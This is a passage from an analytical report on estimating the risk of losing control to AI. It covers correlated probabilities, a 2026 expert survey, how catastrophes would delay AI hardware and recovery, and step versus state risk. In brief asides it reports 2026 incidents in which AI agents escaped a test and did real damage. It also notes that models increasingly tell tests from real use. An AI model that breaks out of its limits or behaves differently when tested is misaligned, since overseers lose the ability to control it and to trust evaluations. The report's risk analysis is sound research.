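The chance of permanent disempowerment is then 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 6 per cent.

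Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Someone who estimates the steps separately may miss a cause that they share. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In a cooperative world, where countries agree on limits, the chances of the three steps are 30, 10 and 5 per cent. In a competitive world, they are 90, 70 and 45 per cent. The averages are still 60, 40 and 25 per cent, which multiply to 6 per cent. But the probability of all three steps happening is 0.15 per cent in the cooperative world and 28.35 per cent in the competitive one, which averages to 14.25 per cent. This is more than double because, if the first step happens, the world is probably the competitive one, where the other steps are more likely too.

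Shared causes matter just as much for safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together in one case in 1,000. If half of each one's failures come from breakdowns in a monitoring system that all three use, they fail together in about one case in 20. Sienicki and Sienicki give no figures but warn that safeguards which look separate may depend on the same communications, institutions or information.

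Leaving out a route can distort the result even more. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. The chance of reaching one of those outcomes by this route is then 2 per cent. If the 14.25 per cent covers only futures without such a catastrophe, the two can be added to give 16.25 per cent. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would report 2 per cent, implicitly assuming that a gradual loss was impossible.

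There is good evidence for the early steps and very little for the last one. Studies of doctors and programmers show that people delegate to AI and sometimes stop checking its work, and the 2026 incidents show that AI agents can break out of their limits. Nobody has observed a society that could never take control back. If we keep the first two numbers from the original example and vary the third from 1 to 50 per cent, the result ranges from 0.24 to 12 per cent. Two people could agree on all the measurements so far and still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of fifty.

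### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed such judgments using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see those of the group and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey listed 24 risks, and each participant rated the severity of only those on which they claimed expertise.

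For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

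Dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking and weapons design, tied for the highest severity score. On average, the experts gave them a 21.5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe without new precautions and 12 per cent with them. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the figures were about 17 and 9 per cent. Loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI, was not among the five most severe risks. The experts' average estimate of the chance that it would lead to catastrophe was between 5 and 10 per cent with new precautions.

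These numbers are high, but they don't measure the chance of permanently losing control. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 without threatening anyone's control of the future. The scale is also a poor measure of gradual loss. People who lived in comfort while AI made every important decision might suffer no deaths or financial losses. An expert could record their condition only by treating it as a collapse of democracy or human rights.

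An average of the experts' ratings for loss of agency is hard to interpret, because their comments suggest that they had quite different things in mind. One mentioned suicides after people had relied on AI for emotional support. Another gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 5 per cent with precautions, because of gradual disempowerment. A third expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could no longer turn them off to find out what was wrong. This expert thought that the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might all fall within the next five years, even though the topic would be neglected.

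Participants disagreed widely about the worst outcomes. The study gives a range of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around the average for dangerous capabilities, which reflects uncertainty about the average. Individual opinions varied much more. On AI with conflicting goals, some participants expected systems by 2030 to complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and feared sustained attacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. Their views did not converge after they saw each other's reasons.

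Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants know about AI risks but have no proven record as forecasters. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for the survey may be unusually worried. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in earlier tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but those were for a far worse event than the one in the survey, the death of about 800 million people. The survey took place before the 2026 incidents, which might have changed some answers.

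Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn readers not to infer it. If 18 risks of 10 per cent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent, but if they always occurred together, it would be 10 per cent.

The survey is more useful for comparing remedies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, argues that guardrails on AI models may not be enough where the problem comes from competition or the replacement of human labour. It suggests competition policy and labour protections as well.

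### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues give no probability for a loss of control. They report that some experts consider it implausible and others likely. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. They also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety. The report covers reliance on AI separately, as a risk to human autonomy, and describes early evidence that such reliance can weaken critical thinking.

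The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does not refute its assessment, because by the report's definition people lose control only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI regained control within weeks. But agents that could not take over anything still got out of a test and did real damage, so the limits of current systems are less reassuring than they may have seemed.

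### Why estimates differ so much

Part of the disagreement is about what "the risk from AI" means. A forecaster may be asked about a million deaths, human extinction or a permanent loss of influence, and a reader may take all three answers as estimates of the same risk. Researchers also sort the risks in different ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions classifications drawn from academic literature, expert workshops, reported incidents, legislation and government policies. A list based on reported incidents would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it could easily miss gradual disempowerment, which may never produce an incident to report.

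Estimates also cover different periods. Saeri and colleagues asked about five years, while the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century at one in ten. Converting an estimate from one period to another requires strong assumptions. A 10 per cent risk every five years would amount to 79 per cent over 75 years if it stayed constant, but the risk from AI will almost certainly change as the technology and safeguards do.

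Forecasts over a short period miss almost all of the risk of gradual loss of control. Suppose people were certain to lose control permanently in 2060 by handing AI a few more decisions each year. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of permanent loss by 2030 at zero, even though the precautions that could have prevented the loss in 2060 might have been easiest to take before 2030.

Past cases offer little help in estimating how likely loss of control is. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail because some of the world's many thousands of dams have failed, but no society has yet lost control to AI, and humanity as a whole could do so permanently only once. Different forecasters therefore reason from different comparisons, such as rentier states or earlier waves of automation. Small incidents will provide better data on how often AI agents exceed their instructions, but because those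 failures are recoverable, they can't show how often a failure would be permanent.

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure for gradual loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence as a number between 0 and 1, but say that nobody has calibrated the scale. The share of national income that goes to wages is easy to track, but it could fall while voters kept full control of their government. The share of AI decisions that people overrule is also ambiguous, because it would fall if the AI improved or if people stopped checking. Testing whether an institution can still work without AI would be more informative, but few institutions do this. A good result in one hospital also would not show that a whole country could switch off its AI systems at once.

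## How a catastrophe would slow the development of AI

All of these ways of losing control to AI depend on AI continuing to improve or spread. A catastrophe could interrupt both. How long the interruption lasted would depend mostly on what survived.

### Disasters in the literature on superintelligence

The idea that a catastrophe would slow AI development first appears as an exception to an argument in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and that superintelligence will come soon after that. He qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. He named disasters, disinclination and active prevention,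 and his example of a disaster was a nuclear war that set technology back enormously.

Chalmers calls a disaster a situational defeater, because it prevents people from building AI even if they still want to. Disinclination is a motivational defeater, meaning that people do not want to build it. A catastrophe could cause both kinds if the survivors lacked chip factories and blamed technology for what had happened.

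Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar list in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They included societal collapse among the "speed bumps" that could delay AI, along with slower progress in computer hardware, a shortage of easy discoveries, and reluctance to develop the technology.

None of these authors claimed that a disaster would rule out superintelligence. Chalmers let the first step take centuries, so his conclusion could still be true if a war delayed AI by 80 years. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Researchers have since published methods that work very well, and copies exist all over the world. A catastrophe today would therefore slow AI mainly by removing hardware, energy, money and people.

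### What AI development needs

Very few factories can make the chips that the most capable AI systems run on. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, and DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) gives a similar figure for advanced AI chips. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts it at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for China's SMIC. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its factories are in Taiwan.

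These factories need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). ASML depends on suppliers such as the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, and heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML can increase production only gradually.

An AI chip also needs stacks of very fast memory and a difficult process called advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Most of the other advanced processors went into products such as phones and laptops. If a disaster halved the supply of all three, AI companies could still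 get enough processors by outbidding phone makers. But they already used over 90 per cent of the memory and packaging, so the output of AI chips would still fall by almost half.

The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. The database behind these figures covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, but Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, in *GPU Clusters*, believe it is broadly representative. Epoch AI also reports that private companies owned 80 per cent of this computing power in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019.

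Every country generates electricity, so the difficulty is getting enough of it to one place. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects America's biggest technology companies to spend around $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US economic output. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

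A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, employ most of the people who have trained a leading AI model, and the engineers who can run an advanced chip factory are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea. Much of what both groups know comes from practice and isn't written down.

Four kinds of catastrophe would damage this list to very different degrees. The delays below are rough judgments.

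| Catastrophe | Main losses | What survives | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis or moderate pandemic | Investment and working time | Nearly everything else | Months to a few years |
| War that cuts chip supply | Much of advanced chip production | Existing data centres, trained models, factories elsewhere | Several years to a decade or more |
| Nuclear war with severe famine | Cities, power grids, trade, perhaps billions of people | Less affected countries, libraries, some computers | Decades, perhaps over a century |
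| General collapse | Industry and perhaps farming | Books, scrap metal, ruins | Centuries or millennia, though optimists expect less |

### A financial crisis or a moderate pandemic

A financial crisis could slow AI development without destroying any machines. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, which measures setbacks in lost years of progress, suggests that the 2008 crisis might have set the world back a couple of years, and gives a depression that sets it back ten years as an example of something worse. Both numbers are guesses about technology in general. AI may be more vulnerable than most technologies because it now depends on so much spending. An analysis of Anthropic's plans from August 2026, listed by Epoch AI, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. That could change quickly if investors panicked.

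If a crisis halved the growth rate of data centres for three years, the record would double every 20 months instead of every ten. It would therefore double 1.8 times in that period instead of 3.6 times. Making up the difference at the old pace would take 18 months, so the crisis would have delayed AI hardware by that long. The delay to AI itself could be shorter, because researchers could spend those years finding better uses for the chips they already had.

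A moderate pandemic might slow AI development even less. Covid-19 killed millions of people and disrupted supply chains worldwide, yet OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, in mid-2020.

A crisis can also slow the development of AI while leading people to hand decisions to it sooner. For example, a company that loses a third of its revenue may stop paying for research and replace its clerks with software that already exists.

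### A war that cuts off chip supply

A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would slow AI development after a delay. Factories make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so deliveries might continue for a few months if the later stages of production took place outside Taiwan. After that, companies would have only the chips they already owned. They could still run their data centres, use their existing models and train new ones. AI would keep improving, but without the growth in computing power that has driven much of its progress.

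Replacing the lost factories could take longer than building TSMC's Arizona plant did. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020 and began producing advanced chips there in volume in late 2024. That took more than four years in peacetime, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. Builders after a war might have neither the engineers nor enough of ASML's machines.

Other parts of the supply chain can grow much faster if the people and equipment survive. Estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's advanced packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many. Governments might also spend far more on new factories than any company would. The United States started the Manhattan Project believing that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and it built its own within about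 three years.

A delay of five to ten years therefore seems plausible, and a longer one if the war spread to other countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. The war could also make governments less cautious with the remaining chips, since each would want better military AI than its enemy.

### A nuclear war with severe famine

Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the death toll could be much lower. But even a far smaller famine would force governments to put food, fuel and transport before data centres.

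Countries far from the fighting might keep their universities, power stations and most of their people. Argentina and New Zealand, for example, export large amounts of food. But neither can make advanced chips, so each would depend on the computers it had when trade stopped. Engineers could repair some machines with parts from broken ones, but the number of working machines would fall every year.

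A trained model is a computer file, and people have stored copies of many models around the world. The files might outlast the companies that made them, but hard drives usually fail within years or decades, and a model is useless without chips that can run it. Books last much longer. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched how civilisation might recover from a collapse, counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide. About 700,000 are in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance, and about 80,000 of those are in countries that also have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

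People have considered protecting this knowledge before. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, secretly asked its chief librarian about copying the most important printed works onto microfilm and burying the copies in several places. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because they thought enough books would probably survive in university towns that no bomb hit directly.

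The same method would not work well for AI. Large models can consist of a trillion or more numbers, called parameters. At two characters per parameter and 3,000 characters per page, a trillion parameters would fill about 670 million pages. Survivors could much more easily preserve a textbook on how to train a model and wait until someone could build the hardware.

If a catastrophe destroyed the chip industry, the need to rebuild it would probably delay AI by several decades, and possibly by more than a century. About 70 years passed between the invention of the transistor in 1947 and the first mass production of chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Survivors would know which inventions worked and could skip many failures, but they would have fewer engineers, less money and no world market across which to spread the cost.

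### A general collapse

The worst case short of extinction is a collapse in which people lose industry. Rodriguez considers an extreme version, in which the survivors also lose farming and live by hunting and gathering. She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. She is less sure about industry, which has appeared only once.

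Her starting point is the roughly 10,000 years between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. She then estimates how much faster or slower the survivors' descendants would be:

| Factor | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Population | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
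| Aversion to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| Product of all five | 2.7 | 90 |

A multiplier above 1 speeds up recovery, and one below 1 slows it down. Together, the multipliers make recovery about 2.7 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialisation. Dividing 10,000 years by these figures gives a recovery time of about 100 to 3,700 years.

But the first industrialisation may have come unusually early. If only one in ten possible histories would have produced it as soon as ours did, the average wait would be about 90,000 years. The same multipliers reduce this to between 1,000 and 33,000 years, which is her pessimistic range.

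The multiplier for resources could be above or below one, because people have already dug up the easiest fuels and minerals but have left much metal and machinery above ground. Rodriguez doubts that a lack of energy would prevent recovery. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850, and people can reach that coal without advanced technology. Repeated collapses would be more dangerous. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that the first recovery would probably still have coal but later ones might not, and that phosphorus for fertiliser could run short by the second or third recovery.

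People may not be able to copy the objects that survive a catastrophe. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make similar concrete. But they had no detailed instructions, whereas libraries now contain instructions for most basic technologies. Even so, Rodriguez expects surviving knowledge to speed recovery by a factor of only 1.1 to 2. She expects surviving institutions and values to speed it by a factor of 5 to 10, though she calls this part of her estimate very speculative.

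That factor matters more than any other. Without it, the estimate of 100 to 3,700 years would become about 1,100 to 18,400 years. The original estimate also leaves out much of the uncertainty about the starting point. If the conditions for industry arise at random, once in 10,000 years on average, the wait would fall between 500 and 30,000 years in 90 per cent of cases. Applying the multipliers to both ends gives a range of 6 to 11,000 years, which is too wide to guide any decision.

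Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for a very long time. Her starting point also goes only as far as the Industrial Revolution, and today's AI took about another 250 years, so recovering factories and steam engines would not be enough to rebuild it.

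### Whether civilisation would recover, and how soon

For most of these timescales, Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 per cent. Her calculation amounts to a race between recovery and a natural disaster that kills everyone. Humans and their close relatives have survived for so long that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes an average of *T* years, the chance that it comes first is

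870,000 / (870,000 + *T*).

For a recovery that takes 3,700 years, this gives 99.6 per cent. The result depends on the extinction rate. The history of our own species alone is shorter, so it can only rule out rates above about 1 in 14,000 a year. At that rate, her estimate falls to 81 per cent for the same recovery time and 32 per cent for a recovery that takes 33,000 years. The calculation also leaves out new wars, engineered diseases and the possibility that people survive indefinitely without rebuilding industry.

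The philosopher William MacAskill is similarly optimistic, putting the chance of recovery at well over 95 per cent even if 99.9 per cent of people died, which would leave about eight million survivors. But a likely recovery could still be slow. A civilisation that took 3,000 years to rebuild would count as a recovery in both estimates, although AI would arrive more than a hundred generations late.

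Others expect recovery within a century. One commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought that, after most kinds of collapse, survivors would be well into 20th-century technology within ten years. The main argument for a fast recovery is that development took so long the first time mostly because people had to invent things, often without knowing they were possible. Survivors would know that aeroplanes and computers work and would have books that explain how. South Korea went from one of the world's poorest countries in the 1950s to a leading producer of memory chips by the 1990s because it could learn from others.

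But South Korea could also buy machines from richer countries and sell them its products. After a global collapse, nobody could sell the survivors a lithography machine. There might also be too few survivors to sustain a chip industry. If a modern chip industry needs a society of at least 100 million people, which is only a guess, eight million survivors would need almost 130 years to reach that number growing at 2 per cent a year, and about 250 years at 1 per cent.

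Much of the disagreement is about how severe the collapse would be. If three billion people survived and some regions kept their factories, a century could be more than enough time to develop advanced AI. A few million people scattered across the world without industry might recover ordinary machines fairly quickly but still need several centuries to produce advanced AI.

### Why the date of the catastrophe matters

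All these delays depend on AI development stopping until people rebuild what they lost. That becomes less likely as AI improves, because survivors could use models that were already trained, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. After a collapse in 2026, survivors would have models that still need a lot of human help to do research, but after one in 2050, they might have one working data centre and a model that could design chips and plan factories. They could then recover advanced AI much sooner, without repeating the research that led to it.

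A later catastrophe could also leave fewer people able to supervise AI. Suppose an electricity company has 200 operators today and an AI system that advises them. If a pandemic kills half of the operators, the other 100 can keep the grid running by working longer shifts. Suppose the pandemic instead happens in twenty years, when the company has only ten operators, who watch an AI system that makes all the decisions. Five operators survive, and none of them has ever balanced the grid by hand. The AI system keeps running the grid with half as many supervisors.

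At present, AI systems could not run for long without people. Data centres need workers to replace broken parts, maintain the cooling and deliver fuel for emergency generators. If robots eventually do this work, AI systems could keep running for years after most of their supervisors had died. Survivors could then find it difficult even to learn which systems were still making decisions, let alone change them.

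A catastrophe that destroyed the data centres would return decisions to people who might no longer have the skills to make them. In Asimov's Eastern Region, the loss of the Machine alone would cause a famine. The more a society depends on AI, the smaller the war or power failure that could make it collapse. Even a government that wanted to end this dependence might use its last working chips to keep the old systems running, so that its people had food in the meantime.

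## Whether a delay lowers the risk or only postpones it

If a war set AI development back by 80 years, it would also delay the danger of losing control to AI by 80 years, leaving a later generation to face it. The danger would shrink only if something useful happened in the meantime, such as progress in alignment or an agreement between countries on which decisions not to hand over to AI.

### Step risk and state risk

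Suppose a hiker has to cross a frozen river and is camping below a cliff from which rocks sometimes fall. The crossing is a *step risk*, which she runs once, and the camp is a *state risk*, which accumulates the longer she stays. Waiting a few days makes sense if the ice is getting thicker, although each night adds to the risk from falling rocks. Otherwise, waiting only adds danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction between step risks and state risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Toby Ord calls step risks transition risks. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks, because each year brings another small chance of disaster. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk, because the first such system either causes an existential catastrophe or is aligned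 and capable enough to prevent later ones, and in both cases the risk stops growing.

A gradual loss of control doesn't fit this scheme well. Once AI can do most work more cheaply than people, competition pushes people out year after year, so the risk accumulates like a state risk. But this starts only when AI reaches that level, so a delay postpones the exposure without shortening it. Two insurers that would have dismissed their clerks in 2035 would dismiss them in 2115 instead, unless lawmakers had used the time to require every insurer to employ clerks.

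### What a year of delay is worth

The 2022 paper estimates how one more year before superintelligence would change the total risk. The author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The author chose a figure below 90 per cent because researchers had already done some work on alignment, and above Ord's 10 per cent for the whole century because Ord assumes that they will do much more. The author also guesses that solving alignment would take about 50 years at a steady pace, so each year of research would cut the risk by one percentage point.

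Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers that could destroy them. The paper uses Ord's estimates of these dangers from *The Precipice*, which are themselves judgments rather than measurements.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for a century | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | Step |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Step |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | Step |
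| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | Step |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | State |

The state risks add up to 0.32 per cent a century, or about 0.003 percentage points a year. A year of delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. The author calls the inputs very uncertain but argues that they only need to be roughly right because the gap is so wide. Even if safety research were 100 times less productive than the author assumes, a year of delay would still remove three times as much risk as it added. If state risks were the only other danger, waiting 1,000 years would add a risk of only about 3 per cent.

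The other risky new technologies in the table carry step risks that total about 8 per cent if they are independent, almost as much as AI. An aligned superintelligence might help people to develop these technologies safely, which is an argument for building it first. If it removed those dangers completely, building it first would carry a total risk of 10 per cent, all from AI. If people developed the other technologies first, the risk from AI would have to fall to about 2 per cent to keep the total the same. The author concludes that one more year of delay might well help, but that hundreds of years probably would not.

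This calculation favors delay because it assumes that researchers would spend the extra time on alignment. After a severe catastrophe, the survivors would be growing food and repairing water supplies, and much of what researchers know today might be lost. The benefit of a year's delay would fall from one percentage point to roughly zero, while the state risks would continue. On the paper's figures, 80 years without research would leave the risk from AI unchanged and add about a quarter of a percentage point of risk from other sources, so the delay would slightly increase the total risk.

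### When extra time is most useful

The same trade-off gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let *h* be the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation in a given year, *p* the risk from building advanced AI now, and *g* the share of that risk that a year of research removes. Waiting another year reduces the risk from AI by *gp*. It costs *h*(1 − *p*), because a disaster in that year would destroy a future that AI would otherwise have spared. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first quantity is larger, which means as long as

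*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

If the yearly risk from other dangers (*h*) is 0.1 per cent, roughly Ord's estimates for them spread evenly over the century, and research removes 3 per cent of the remaining AI risk each year (*g*), people should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 3.2 per cent. If *g* is zero, the threshold is 100 per cent and waiting is never worthwhile. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which also weighs AI against other dangers, calls any such figure very speculative, but its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

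*g* is unlikely to stay constant from year to year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate safety progress until artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers can't study a system that hasn't been built. Once they have the system, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before wide deployment. In many versions of his model, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

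Bostrom's recommendation to hurry depends on whose interests count. He considers only people who are alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day, and hopes that superintelligence could cure ageing. In his simplest example, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its arrival, so their life expectancy improves even if there is a 97 per cent chance that it kills them immediately. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept far less risk and wait longer. In an online note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

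His idea about the pace of safety research does not depend on those values. If he is right, extra time helps most when researchers have advanced systems to study. A catastrophe before anyone had built such systems would therefore add time at a stage when safety research achieves less, and hardly anyone would be doing that research after the catastrophe.

### Running the risk again after a setback

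William MacAskill considers a case where a setback comes after people have built superintelligence and survived it, so they lose the technology and have to develop it again. *First-run risk* is the chance of existential catastrophe when people develop advanced AI without a setback, and *rerun risk* is the chance of one when they develop it after a setback.

Let *p* be the risk in each run and *q* the chance that a civilisation that survives its first run later suffers a catastrophic setback. MacAskill takes *p* from Ord's total for all existential risks this century, about 17 per cent, and supposes that *q* is 10 per cent. Of 1,000 civilisations like ours, 170 would end in the first run. Of the 830 survivors, 83 would suffer a setback, and about 14 of those would end in the rerun. The total is 184, or 18.4 per cent. In general, with *E* as the total chance of existential catastrophe,

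*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*.

A civilisation might suffer more than one setback. Each one puts it back at the start, where its total chance of disaster is again *E*. The last *p* in the formula therefore becomes *E*:

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which rearranges to *E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

With the same numbers, this gives a total of 18.5 per cent, so further setbacks hardly matter when each is unlikely. If *q* were 50 per cent, the total would be 29 per cent.

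The effect is larger for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war destroys advanced AI after people have developed it safely, and a 10 per cent chance that developing it again ends in existential catastrophe. Nuclear war would then indirectly add 0.5 percentage points, for a total of 0.6 per cent, six times Ord's figure.

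MacAskill published this as a draft for comment, and said he wrote it in about a day, using AI wherever he could. One reader noticed that he first defined the end of the dangerous period as the point when civilisation is secure, and later as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is a much lower bar. MacAskill agreed that the wording had shifted, and said the relevant point was when people had solved alignment even for superintelligence. Another reader doubted that a pandemic could undo so much once robots did most of the work, since robots don't fall ill. If that reader is right, 10 per cent is too high for *q*. A third thought that even a ten-year setback might force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, which would make *q* higher.

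The algebra holds for any numbers. The dispute is about how safe the world would be after superintelligence. MacAskill thinks several rival powers might control such systems, and he expects defences against engineered diseases to take time to build. Someone who thinks an aligned superintelligence would end wars and pandemics within months would set *q* close to zero, which would almost remove the second run from the calculation.

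### A catastrophe before advanced AI

MacAskill's formula covers a setback that makes people face the danger twice. If a catastrophe came before advanced AI, people would face the danger once, but later and in a different world, so the formula does not settle whether the catastrophe would lower the risk. MacAskill did not work out this case, and the arithmetic below is this report's own.

Let *r* be the chance that civilisation recovers far enough to build advanced AI, and *p*₂ the rerun risk. AI can cause an existential catastrophe only if people recover and then lose control, so the risk from AI is *r* × *p*₂. But a civilisation that dies out or never recovers has also lost its potential for good, which makes that outcome an existential catastrophe as well. The total risk is

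(1 − *r*) + *r* × *p*₂.

Suppose that *r* is 95 per cent, near the lower end of the optimistic estimates of recovery, and that the first-run and rerun risks are both 10 per cent. The risk from AI falls from 10 to 9.5 per cent, so the counter-argument is correct in a narrow sense, but the whole reduction comes from futures in which civilisation never recovers and so never builds advanced AI. Including those futures, the total risk rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

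| Chance of recovery | Risk from AI if rerun risk is 10% | Total existential risk | Rerun risk below which the total falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 19% | No value is low enough |
| 95% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.9% | 9.99% | 10.09% | 9.9% |

The last column shows how much safer the second attempt would have to be for the catastrophe to reduce the total risk. With a 95 per cent chance of recovery, the survivors' descendants would have to face no more than about half the risk that people face now. With a 99 per cent chance, a modest improvement would be enough. If the chance of failing to recover is as large as the risk in the first attempt, even a perfectly safe second attempt would not reduce the total.

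These figures leave out later disasters. Suppose a recovered civilisation has a 20 per cent chance of another setback before it builds advanced AI, and each setback brings a new chance that recovery fails. With *r* at 95 per cent and *p*₂ at 10 per cent, the total rises from 14.5 to about 15.6 per cent. A world that avoided the first catastrophe could suffer a later one too. If it faced the same 20 per cent chance, its total would rise from 10 to about 11.1 per cent, so the gap between the two worlds would stay almost the same.

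Recovery from a milder catastrophe is nearly certain, so its effect on the overall risk depends almost entirely on how risky AI is when development resumes. If a war cut off the supply of chips for eight years and safety research continued at half its normal pace, four years' worth of research would get done. On the figures in the 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, that would reduce the risk from AI by four points. But the war might add more than four points by leaving hostile governments that develop AI as fast as they can. The paper warns that war could raise the risk in this way, because safety measures often depend on cooperation between countries.

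Risk estimates that stop at a fixed date can make a delay look like a reduction. Ord's 10 per cent estimate, for example, covers only this century. If a collapse in 2030 delayed advanced AI until 2150, the risk from AI before 2100 would drop almost to zero, but people in 2150 might face the same risk as people today.

Postponement could still have some value, because even if the later risk were the same, several generations would have lived first. After an ordinary delay those generations might be numerous and well off, but after a collapse they would be few and poor. The calculation also leaves out the people the catastrophe killed, because (1 − *r*) is only the chance that civilisation never recovers. A famine that killed five billion people would add nothing to it if the survivors rebuilt.

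### Chance and unknown facts

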